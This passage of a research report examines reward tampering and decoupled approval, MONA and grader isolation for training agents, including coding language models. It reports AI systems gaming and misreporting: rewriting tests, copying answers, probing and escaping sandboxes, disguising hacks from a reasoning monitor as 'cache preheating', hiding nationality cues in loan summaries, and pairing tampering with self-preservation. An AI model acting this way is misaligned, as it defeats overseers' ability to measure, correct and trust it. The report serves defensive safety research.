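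Kosoy's agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, favoring likelier ones, and follows the best policy under it for a fixed number of steps before picking again. If any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take the action the agent is about to take, the agent delegates to the advisor instead. It updates its beliefs from everything it observes and drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

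Suppose the assistant is considering rewriting the satisfaction file, and one of its hypotheses implies that the advisor would never do so. The assistant delegates to the advisor, who books the ticket instead. Each such observation lowers the probability of the hypotheses in which the advisor sometimes rewrites files, so the assistant learns to leave the file alone without ever having touched it.

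The advisor doesn't have to be very good at the task, and the agent can end up outperforming it. Kosoy requires only that the advisor never enters a trap and that it takes a best long-run action with at least some minimum probability. If H is the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), its total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer raises the bound on regret by a factor of 1,000 but the number of delegations by a factor of only about 10.

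However, Kosoy's agent knows its reward function from the start and is uncertain only about the environment and the advisor, so the theorem about irreversible mistakes doesn't cover corrupted feedback. The theory of decoupled approval does, but it doesn't stop irreversible mistakes. Kosoy's theorem also requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

Later work relaxes some of these limits. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and whose only objective is to avoid catastrophe. They show that, in general, the agent must either keep asking forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic, the agent can become safe while asking less and less often.

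*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent applies what it has learned to similar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking approaches zero. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a state grows. With n dimensions, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 for one dimension and 530,000 for ten.

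These methods require the mentor to respond before the agent acts, a delay that decoupled approval was meant to avoid. A designer could combine the two approaches by requiring permission for unfamiliar actions and using decoupled approval for familiar ones. But it is hard to decide what counts as unfamiliar. An edit to the satisfaction file looks much like thousands of harmless file edits, so an agent that judged similarity by appearance might make it without asking.

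### What a trained network does elsewhere

The same resemblance could lead to tampering even when the training feedback is perfect. DA-QL's convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks, which use the same parameters in many situations. Suppose the assistant edits a thousand configuration files, with its user's approval, before it encounters the satisfaction file. It might edit that one too, although no update has rewarded tampering. If this happens during training, queries about the edit will get low scores and training can correct the habit, but nothing will correct it if the first opportunity to tamper comes after training.

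Uesato and colleagues leave open whether agents can still have tampering incentives when good safeguards prevent tampering throughout training. They suggest first studying decoupled approval with linear function approximation, which is simpler than neural networks but already has actions and states sharing parameters. *REALab* describes a practical version of the problem, in which agents didn't explore enough to learn that tampering was possible when the registers were too far from the apples. The absence of tampering in such an agent is poor evidence of how it would behave next to a register.

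*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader problem of goal misgeneralization, in which an AI behaves as intended during training and testing but has learned a goal that leads it to behave differently once deployed. For example, one assistant might learn to do what its user approves of, and another to get high numbers into the feedback file. If neither could tamper during training, they would behave identically and receive the same scores, so the scores could not be used to select the first over the second. Bengio and colleagues warn that tampering combined with self-preservation is the best strategy for a reward-maximizing system wherever it is feasible.

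Decoupled approval can distinguish between the two assistants if training includes chances to tamper. An assistant that pursued high scores would choose to rewrite the file. Because its queries come from the same policy as its actions, it would also often ask the supervisor about rewriting the file, and the supervisor would give that action a low score. This is a reason to include opportunities for tampering in training, as long as their effects are reversible, instead of only blocking access to the feedback.

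Myopic training doesn't settle the matter either, because the trained agent may still consider long-term consequences. To predict that its user will approve of checking the calendar before buying a ticket, the assistant has to represent, in some form, the wasted purchase that the check prevents. An agent trained on ordinary rewards with a high discount factor would have to learn much the same thing. Any set of approval scores can be converted into rewards that make a far-sighted agent choose the same actions. Each reward is the action's approval score minus γ times the best approval score available in the next state.

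This weakens one argument for decoupled approval. If catastrophic tampering is too difficult to happen by accident, a system would have to plan it, and the important question is whether training produces such a system. Short-sighted training objectives don't obviously prevent that. The stronger argument for approval is that errors in it are less dangerous than errors in a reward. A reward for collecting berries could favor seizing all the land where berries grow, while a supervisor asked directly about seizing the land would probably say no.

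Recent experiments with language models show that a model's behavior outside its training tasks is hard to predict and can depend on what it learned earlier. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for exploiting flaws in coding tasks. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one benchmark of coding problems, but only slightly on two others. Models that had first gone through character training, which rewards behavior in line with a written constitution, also learned to hack in coding tasks. But on text tasks unlike those in training, they hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

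*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether changing a model's beliefs can contain the effects of rewarding it for hacking. The model was first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. It was then trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by hard-coding the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests ran. Ending the program early is close to tampering in the narrow sense, since the program reports success without being checked. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior learned in one kind of task spreads to unrelated ones.

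Neither experiment used decoupled approval, but the results suggest that designers can't count on a model's earlier training to limit the consequences if hacking still earns reward during training. This strengthens the case for removing the incentive to hack. Neither experiment tests whether a language model trained without that incentive would also refrain from tampering in unfamiliar situations.

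## Who can judge an action that was never taken?

Decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper only if the supervisor can score actions that the agent hasn't carried out. Suppose the assistant books a train ticket but asks the user to score a different action, rewriting the satisfaction file. The user has to score the rewrite without seeing what it would have done. Many training signals can't score an action that wasn't taken, and the people and programs that can may get the score wrong.

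### Feedback that can answer the question

Feedback is queryable if someone can produce it from the situation and a description of the action. Suppose an online shop trains an agent to choose offers and rewards it for each sale. If the agent shows a visitor a discount but asks for feedback on free shipping, the shop can't provide it, because the visitor never saw that offer. The shop knows whether the discount led to a sale, but training on that result would be ordinary coupled training, in which the feedback is about the executed action.

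| Feedback | What it requires | Can it judge an action not taken? |
|---|---|---|
| A person's judgement of a proposal | The situation and the proposal | Yes |
| A reward model that reads proposals | The situation and the proposal | Yes |
| A value estimate, Q(s, k) | The state and the action | Yes |
| A person's rating of a finished job | The finished job | No |
| The result of a test run | Running the code | No |
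| A sale, a click or a game score | The event itself | No |

A reward model, which is a program trained to predict people's judgements, can judge an action that was never taken only if it evaluates the proposal. A model that scores a screenshot of the result can't do this, because an action that was never taken has no result to capture. The simulated supervisor in REALab was a value estimate, so it could score any available action at any time.

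A designer might run the queried code in a disposable copy of the system, so that tests can score an action the agent never took. This protects the original system from damage, but the code can still corrupt its own score. If it rewrites the tests so that they always pass, the copy reports a pass, and the query about rewriting the tests gets the inflated score. Decoupling offers no protection here because every query about tampering also carries out that tampering in the copy.

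### What the supervisor has to know

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling may make approval harder to give, because the supervisor has to work out what an unobserved action would have led to. For example, an agent that books trains might propose a cheap connection that the user doubts will work. In coupled training, the user can wait and see whether it does before giving approval. With decoupled approval, the agent may have booked a different train, so the user has to judge the connection without seeing how it would have turned out.

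Sometimes the query and the executed action match by chance, and the user could then check the outcome before giving a score. The user should not do this, because true feedback in the formal model depends only on the query and the state in which the agent asked it. Suppose the assistant rewrites the file while asking about rewriting it, and the user then checks the file and finds a record of excellent service. If this raises the score, tampering has inflated the feedback on tampering but not on other actions. One precaution would be to hide from supervisors which action the agent carried out.

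Approval doesn't have to be precise. Booking the ticket deserves an 8 and rewriting the file a 2, so the user could misjudge each by almost 3 points without reversing their order. Random errors that average to zero only slow learning down. Systematic errors matter only if they are larger than the gap between two actions' scores.

The size of the gaps between scores matters too, because a real agent never learns everything perfectly. If the user spreads scores from 1 to 10 on every question, training puts as much pressure on how the assistant phrases a greeting as on which ticket it buys. Uesato and colleagues suggest giving nearly constant approval when the choice is unimportant, so that training focuses on the choices that matter. They consider this an advantage over imitating a demonstrator, which penalizes every mismatch with the demonstrator's action, however trivial.

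An action is also hard to judge because its value depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the assistant can book a direct train, worth 8 to the user, or a cheaper trip with a connection that it will later have to rebook. The cheaper trip is worth 10 if the assistant rebooks the connection and 0 if it doesn't. A user who assumes the assistant will rebook gives the cheaper trip a 10. But if the assistant rebooks only half the time, the trip is worth 5 on average, and training pushes the assistant towards the worse choice.

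Uesato and colleagues therefore say that approval should ideally reflect an action's value under the agent's current policy, not under the best one. In the example, the user would rate the cheaper trip below the direct train until the assistant remembered to rebook more than 80% of the time, and above it after that. They point out that supervisors would have to keep revising their scores as the agent improved, which may be unnatural for people. Their simulated supervisor estimated values for the best policy, so the experiments don't show how much this matters. Scoring by current habits could also leave the assistant with little practice at rebooking, because it would be steered towards direct trains.

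### The cost of asking

Uesato and colleagues call the amount of feedback their agents needed a limitation, especially for approval, because human judgement is expensive. They are somewhat encouraged by earlier systems that learned Atari Bowling and simple 3D levels in Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Those systems also learned from unscored experience by training to reconstruct what they saw.

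The supervisor doesn't have to judge every step. If the designer picks the steps to score without regard to the query, the average update keeps its direction, but there are fewer updates. Scoring 1% of the 100 million steps in a REALab run would take one person about 12 days, working nonstop at one judgement per second. That is still impractical, and learning from so few scores would be slower and noisier.

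Judging larger actions reduces the number of judgements and can make each one easier, but it also gives the agent more room to do damage before anyone scores it. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, told Filan in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025) that he would choose the largest step within which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For a research agent, this might mean judging an hour of work at a time instead of a day.

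### Help from other AI systems

A supervisor can also get help from AI. Uesato and colleagues mention amplification, in which the agent being trained assists its own supervisor, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to make a person's decision easier. Filan suggested that such help might let people accurately judge larger steps. Lindner imagines combining it with MONA but leaves open how well this would work for steps of different lengths. He does think that judging an idea is much easier than producing one. When he advises students, he often recognizes an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have come up with himself.

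An AI system can also replace the human supervisor, which is cheaper but makes the wording of each query more important. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), 15 language models decided whether to approve an agent's requests. Depending on the model, they caught between 13% and 52% of the bad requests when they read the agent's own description, and between 90% and 100% when they read a trusted rendering of the request. With the trusted rendering, the models also rejected 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they read the agent's description.

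### Proposals that mislead the supervisor

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah observes that information about what counts as tampering has to come from somewhere, and that a human overseer is the natural source. Decoupled approval requires only that the overseer see no merit in tampering, not that they recognize or penalize it. Shah considers this an undemanding assumption.

The assumption fails when tampering appears to have merit. Suppose the assistant describes the rewrite as "repair the ratings file so that it displays correctly", and the user rates this a 9 while still rating booking the ticket an 8. The 9 is the supervisor's sincere answer, so the formal model counts it as true feedback, and it reaches the learning algorithm uncorrupted. A decoupled agent therefore learns to prefer the rewrite, as the theory predicts.

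The extra 7 points belong to the query, so they don't cancel, and they don't depend on what the agent does. An action can inflate feedback about itself only after the agent takes it, which limits the harm while the action is rare. A misleading description works every time the agent asks about it, even if the agent has never tampered with anything. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive. If it tries several descriptions and one happens to score higher, the learning rule makes that one more common.

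Programs that score proposals have the same weakness. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes language models trained with a judge that scored each step of a solution. Under one scoring rule, the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the overall verdict made up 60%. The models learned to break simple operations into many small steps, which raised the proportion of correct ones. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with basic additions spread over several lines. The feedback channel had not failed, but the judge gave high scores to padded solutions, and it would have given them the same scores if the model had drafted them and never submitted them.

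A designer can reduce this problem by having a trusted program, rather than the agent, describe each query to the supervisor. For an edit to the satisfaction file, the program could show the exact lines that would change. This works best when the harm is visible in the action itself, and less well when the supervisor would have to foresee harmful consequences that come later.

### Approval for the action taken

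*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most developed method that relies on a supervisor's foresight, and it does not use decoupling. It gives each action a score of r^I + r^A, where r^I is the immediate reward from the environment and r^A is the supervisor's approval. Training maximizes this sum for the current step only. The supervisor scores the action the agent has taken, but must not base the score on the action's actual consequences.

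Because training is myopic, an action that sets up later tampering gets no credit for the inflated scores that follow. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a version of this claim. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning could gain from controlling every state and reward after its action, while one trained with MONA could gain only from controlling the current step's outcome, reward and approval. They acknowledge that the MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the person who gives the approval.

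Decoupling would add protection against an action that inflates its own score, but the agent would have to do without the immediate reward, which is a measured outcome, or ask the supervisor to estimate it. A query would also have to be complete before anyone carries it out. An hour of work on a computer includes hundreds of responses from websites and programs, and an agent can't write out its actions in advance because they depend on those responses. The supervisor would therefore have to judge a plan for the hour's work, rather than the record of it that a supervisor using MONA can read.

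Farquhar and colleagues also show that an agent can surpass its supervisor. Suppose approval equals the total reward that an expert would expect to collect from the next state onwards. An agent that always takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval then does at least as well as the expert, because it makes the best available choice now and could follow the expert's policy afterwards. This is the standard policy improvement theorem, and it also applies to decoupled approval when the approval scores are accurate values for the expert's policy.

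It is less clear how far an agent could go beyond its supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move, because human supervisors wouldn't see its value in advance. Filan is less sure, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. To measure the limit, he proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how much stronger than the amateur it gets.

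### What MONA's experiments with language models found

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each task has two steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward from the second step also reinforces the first, but in MONA it doesn't.

In the first task, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code. Another language model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Asked to sort a list, it wrote ten copies of a test in which the list was already sorted, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent instead called Python's built-in sorting function. Over ten runs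 of each method, MONA agents had lower observed scores but did better on separate tests they had never seen.

Filan objected to this result because trivial tests are correct, so a judge of correctness should score them as highly as thorough ones. A myopic agent would then have no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the judge probably favored thorough tests a little, although it was told to assess only correctness. He sees this as a fair model of a person who vaguely senses that ten identical tests are strange. But the team didn't test a judge that scored correctness alone, so part of MONA's success may come from the judge favoring thorough tests without being told to.

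In the other task, the loan application task, the model summarizes an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

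MONA agents scored roughly the most that should have been possible without knowing an applicant's nationality. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored more, even though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in their summaries. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, these agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed. One summary described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but expressed doubt about an English applicant's identical finances.

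### Outcomes in place of foresight

Predicting an action's consequences well takes a lot of effort, so an alternative is to let the action play out and score the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a common way to do this for mathematical reasoning. A program continues a partial solution many times and scores the latest step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. Nobody has to label the steps by hand, but the scores still depend on the final answer and can be less reliable than labels from people or language models.

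Farquhar and colleagues made a similar substitution in the loan application task. They had a frozen model, which training doesn't change, make a loan decision from each summary, and they scored the summary by that decision. The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its future self, but it could influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and multi-step reward hacking returned.

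A further analysis suggests why a frozen model was so easy to influence. Farquhar and colleagues compared the loan decisions of an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning with those of a frozen model, both based on summaries the agent had written. Early in training, the two scored about equally well. A gloomy summary makes almost any reader inclined to refuse a loan, so the agent could influence the frozen model through tone, without a shared code. Later, the agent scored much better than the frozen model, which suggests that it had learned signals only it could read fully. Scoring summaries with a frozen model therefore rules out a private code but still allows influence through tone.

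Decoupling wouldn't have fixed this. Suppose the agent had submitted one summary for the real loan decision and a second, independently drawn, for scoring. The second summary's tone would still have affected the frozen model's score, so the error would have come from the queried summary itself.

Training on outcomes can still work better when the supervisor can't foresee where an action will lead. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with a judge that scored each turn. After about 30 updates, the judge's scores kept rising while the quality of the results fell. The agent had learned to keep gathering evidence, and it ran out of turns before finishing in 44% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained only on results. The judge seems to have rewarded each search without accounting for the turns it used up.

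The remedy in that case was to reduce the judge's influence to zero between updates 20 and 30 and train on results alone from then on. On three of the task types, the agent then scored slightly higher on average than one trained on results throughout. This remedy is sensible when nobody can corrupt the measurement of results, but it brings back the original problem if the agent can.

### Six ways to construct approval

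Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of producing approval by how much the score depends on what actually happens. From roughly the safest to the least safe, they are:

1. **The supervisor imagines finishing the task themselves.** They approve an action if it would help them do so. This is very safe, but the agent can learn only plans that the supervisor could complete.
2. **The supervisor predicts how useful the action will be in the agent's hands.** They don't see what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main language model experiments.
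3. **The supervisor delegates the prediction.** A research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, may see further than the supervisor does.
4. **The supervisor finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result becomes the score.** The agent can then gain by nudging the supervisor towards a reward hack. The frozen model in the loan application task played the supervisor's part.
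5. **The agent finishes the task in a simulator.** This gives much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.
6. **The agent finishes the task in reality.** With the usual calculations, this simply is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The first three methods produce queryable feedback. The fourth and fifth can score an action that the agent never took in reality, but only by simulating it, which has the same drawback as the disposable copy. The ranking is a conjecture that Farquhar and colleagues leave others to test in a realistic setting.

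When a supervisor delegates forecasting, a better forecast isn't always safer. In the loan application task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hinted at nationality and correctly bet that it would lead to a high reward. The supervisor would see only the high price and approve. Filan concluded from cases like this that the danger comes from a supervisor who foresees the good result of a reward hack but not the bad way it is achieved. A supervisor who doesn't foresee the benefit won't reward the hack, and one who understands the hack will reject it.

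In the satisfaction file example, such a supervisor would be a user who hears that an edit will raise the assistant's ratings by 10 points and approves it because higher ratings sound good. Lindner agreed that this kind of supervisor would defeat MONA, but he found it hard to think of realistic cases apart from prediction markets. Filan suggested that an agent might set up a company or write a program to pursue some goal. A supervisor could reasonably predict that the company or program would achieve the goal without being able to predict how.

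### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Camera Dropbox, the grid task in which an agent can block a camera and score twice, lets researchers vary the quality of approval precisely. Farquhar and colleagues started with approval based on perfect foresight and added random noise. As the noise increased, the agent needed to look more steps ahead to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good performance without reward hacking. In another test, training with MONA and perfect approval taught an agent that always blocked the camera to stop, so the method can remove reward hacking as well as prevent it.

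Perfect foresight isn't available for most real tasks, so Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers in a study published in March 2026. Both classifiers take the time, the state and the action as input. One estimates the probability that the agent will behave as intended, and the other estimates the probability that it will hack the reward. The approval score is the difference between the two probabilities. This supervisor contains much more information about tampering than the one Shah has in mind, because one of its classifiers detects reward hacking.

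The best agent with learned approval never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Its classifiers learned from 512 examples, and the agent trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original.

The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe. To hack, the agent must block the camera and push in both boxes, which takes more skill than pushing in one, and it rarely managed even that. Farquhar and colleagues found that a fully myopic agent with no approval couldn't learn the task, so an uninformative supervisor could also produce an agent that never hacks. Heath raises the same possibility and adds that most of the results come from single runs. Training for a million steps with the same classifiers would be more informative, because the agent would either learn the task,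 learn to exploit the classifiers' mistakes, or keep failing for reasons other than a lack of practice.

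## Can it protect the training of language-model agents, and what are the alternatives?

Language-model agents are an obvious candidate for decoupled approval because they write and run code on machines that may also hold the tests used to score them, but nobody appears to have published such an application as of December 2026. Most of these agents learn from test results, and a test can't score code that nobody has run.

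### How often language models interfere with their grading

In 2024, Anthropic investigated how specification gaming by a language model could develop into reward tampering in a controlled setting. More recent studies use realistic coding tasks. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 256 code repositories with exploitable graders. In some repositories, the model could edit the tests or the helper program that compares its output with the right answer. In others, it could read the expected answers from a file.

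Lu and colleagues counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the visible tests but failed a separate correctness check. Over 160 training steps, 36.9% of attempts were hacks. The rate stayed low for the first 50 steps, then climbed, and averaged 66% over the last ten.

These figures don't show how often hacking would arise naturally, because the researchers trained the model on 3,000 examples of hacking and 8,000 examples of honest work before reinforcement learning began. The count also mixes tampering with copying. Editing a test is tampering in the narrow sense because it changes the score the model's code receives, but copying the expected answers leaves the grader working as designed.

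Developers' reports mostly describe models copying existing code. According to *Maco-RL* (2026), models in training retrieved published bug fixes from a project's version history and copied missing functions from leftover build files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar behavior, including a case in which a model downloaded the latest version of a plotting library to read the relevant code.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models would look for answers when none were available. The models worked on 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, with no network access and no trace of later versions of the code. Nearly every model searched anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some searches went beyond the project's files to the rest of the disk and the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment the model ran in.

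Reports of frontier models tampering with a grader are rarer. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that incidents, including disabled checks, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Developers try to train such behavior away, so a low rate in a finished model is weak evidence of how often it occurs during training. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

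Training can also make a model more responsive to whatever it believes is scoring it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the model's developer preferred the opposite; in the other, these preferences were reversed. They then measured how far each copy's code followed the grader's supposed preference. They repeated this at several points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and the grader's influence tended to grow as training went on. A model like this might deliberately search for a way to tamper with its feedback, whereas the assistant with the satisfaction file had to discover the edit by chance.

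The effects of reward hacking may extend beyond coding. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ones. The three researchers reproduced some of this effect outside Anthropic's training systems.

### Actions, queries and channels for a coding agent

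Suppose a language model is fixing a bug. At each step, it reads the transcript so far, reasons in writing and issues a command, such as an edit to a file. The terms of decoupled approval would apply as follows:

| Term | Meaning for a coding agent |
|---|---|
| State | The task, the transcript so far and the files |
| Executed action | The reasoning and command that the agent carries out |
| Query action | A second piece of reasoning and a command, drawn from the same state and never run |
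| Supervisor | A person or model that reads the query and scores it |
| Feedback channel | Every file, program and connection between the supervisor's score and the training update |

A language model writes a query one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the query's log-probability in the update is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

The agent has to sample both its reasoning and its command twice. If it sampled two commands from a single chain of reasoning that ended in a plan to edit the tests, both commands would probably edit them. If the first command then inflated the second's score, training would reinforce the reasoning behind both and again reward tampering.

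Writing a second draft takes fairly little extra computation. As a rough example, suppose an attempt has 50 steps, and at each step the agent writes 200 tokens and gets 600 tokens of output back. With decoupling, the agent writes 20,000 tokens instead of 10,000, but it runs no extra commands, and the update still covers only 10,000 tokens. The supervisor needs more computation. A judge model that reread the whole transcript for each query would read about a million tokens. If it stored its earlier computations, it would process only about 50,000.

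The bigger obstacle is that decoupled approval would train agents on an opinion about each step instead of on test results. Gui points out that training on test results scales well because it needs no human judgement.

The judge could still read the results of tests the agent had run earlier, because these are part of the state. But if an earlier command had altered the tests, the judge would be relying on false evidence. The resulting errors could easily differ from one query to the next, and then they wouldn't cancel.

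### Replies that nobody carries out

In much language-model training, the model takes no actions that could alter the feedback channel. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it typically writes a reply to a prompt, and a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the reply without anyone executing it. Decoupled approval would sample a second reply and score that one instead, which wouldn't change the average update. A reply that contains code could alter the channel if the grader runs the code, as the grader did in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

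Decoupling doesn't prevent a model's replies from influencing the data that the reward model learns from. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) first trained a model to give two kinds of reply to prompts containing "can you": good replies that mentioned "AI" and worse replies that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on those rankings and used it to train the original model further. The proportion of replies mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%.

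When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the pairs used to train the reward model, the preferred reply mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't, and the reverse was true of only 0.1%. The reward model therefore learned to favor the word as well as quality. Human judges showed much the same pattern.

Despite the paper's title, this isn't tampering in the narrow sense, because the rankings were sincere and reached the learning algorithm unaltered. The same link between quality and the word "AI" would have appeared in independently drawn replies, so decoupling would have made no difference.

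### Eight attempts at one task

Coding agents often learn from groups of attempts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Lu and colleagues used, a model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Even without decoupling, this cancels corruption that affects the whole group equally, but not corruption that benefits only the attempt that caused it.

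In an example invented for this report, a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. Seven deserve a score of 1, and the eighth, which rewrites the tests instead of fixing the bug, deserves 0. The tampering adds 8 points, either to every attempt's score or only to the eighth's.

| Corruption | Score of tampering attempt | Score of each other attempt | Average | Tampering attempt relative to average | Each other attempt relative to average |
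|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.875 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| 8 points for all attempts | 8 | 9 | 8.875 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| 8 points for the tampering attempt | 8 | 1 | 1.875 | +6.125 | −0.875 |

If all eight attempts receive the extra 8 points, the average rises by 8 and the relative scores stay the same. If only the tampering attempt receives them, the average rises by 1, so that attempt gains 7 relative to the average and each of the others loses 1. Training then reinforces the tampering and discourages the seven honest attempts.

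GRPO usually also divides the relative scores by the group's standard deviation. This limits the effect of a large bonus but doesn't correct the sign. In the example, tampering changes the attempt's score from −2.65 to +2.65, and the score would still be +2.65 if the tampering had added 800 points.

Separate sandboxes usually produce the harmful case. Training systems commonly run each attempt in its own disposable copy of the environment, as Gui did in testing, so that attempts can't interfere with each other. If the grader then runs the tests from that copy, an attempt that rewrites the tests changes only its own score. To inflate every score, it would have to alter something that all the attempts share, such as the server that records the scores, and even then it wouldn't change scores recorded earlier.

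Decoupling could cancel the effect of the 8 extra points if a judge supplied the scores and they passed through the sandboxes. Suppose the model wrote eight more sets of edits as queries, and the training system randomly assigned one to each sandbox. Each query would have a one-in-eight chance of receiving the extra points. This would add an average of 1 point to every query, so the expected differences between their scores would not change. But a judge that only reads text doesn't need to send scores through a sandbox the agent controls. If the judge runs on another machine and reports directly to the training program, the agent can't corrupt the scores this way.

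### Keeping the grader out of reach

Isolating the grader is the most direct defense. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies the hacking that results when a model is allowed to rewrite its own test function. It acknowledges that restricting the model's permissions is generally simpler than the paper's remedy, which acts on the model's internal representations.

Isolation requires designers to find every route to the grader. *Maco-RL* removed leaked version histories and leftover copies of the code, and restored protected test files so that an agent's changes to them couldn't affect its score. *MiMo-V2.6* used a dedicated "hack agent" to probe its environments. The agent found many weaknesses that hadn't been seen in training or removed in earlier cleanups.

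Lu and colleagues compared repairing tasks before training with repairing them during it. When a larger model inspected each task before training, it fixed only 9 of the 256 tasks, and 37% of attempts were still hacks. Extending these repairs to similar tasks covered 192 of the 256 and reduced hacking to 0.05%.

Their main method repairs the environment during training. If an attempt passes in a suspicious way, for instance by editing a protected file, it keeps its reward, but the repair model tries to patch the environment. The patch takes effect only if it leaves the task unchanged, makes the exploit fail and still lets a known good solution pass. If the suspicious attempt was honest, no patch should be able to block it and still accept other good solutions. With this method, 0.06% of attempts were hacks. On new tasks with unrepaired graders, a model trained this way solved 47% within eight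 tries, compared with 22% for a model trained with no defense.

Keeping the reward in place removes an immediate reason for the model to hide the exploit. When Lu and colleagues instead penalized attempts flagged by a monitor that read the model's reasoning, nearly 40% of attempts were hacks, slightly more than with no defense. The model learned to get around the monitor, as happened with the detector in REALab, by describing loading the expected answers as "cache preheating". But a penalty based on what the code did when it ran kept hacking to 0.14%, so training doesn't defeat every detector. That penalty also punished more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks.

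Even a fully isolated grader can have incomplete tests. On 32 locked-down tasks with only two or three tests each, 22.3% of attempts were hacks. In one task, both public examples had the answer 1, so the model returned 1 for every input of the same form. Automatically generated tests reduced hacking on these tasks to 2.1%. Decoupling wouldn't fix incomplete tests either, although a judge who read the code might have noticed the shortcut.

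Isolation can also fail or come too late. An outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. In another of Lu and colleagues' experiments, repairs to the graders began after a model had learned to hack. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88% to zero within two training steps, but 86% of the model's attempts on new tasks with unrepaired graders were still hacks.

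### Refusing to learn from suspicious rewards

Opryshko and colleagues developed Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) to keep an agent from learning from corrupted rewards, even if it receives them. MCVL is a practical version of current-reward-function optimization, in which an agent judges a possible change by its current standards.

The agent checks only experiences whose reward differs from its prediction by more than a set threshold. For each check, it compares two temporary copies of itself, one trained with the experience and one without it. In most of the gridworld tasks, each copy trains for at least 5,000 updates, then plays simulated episodes that the agent scores with its current estimates of reward and value.

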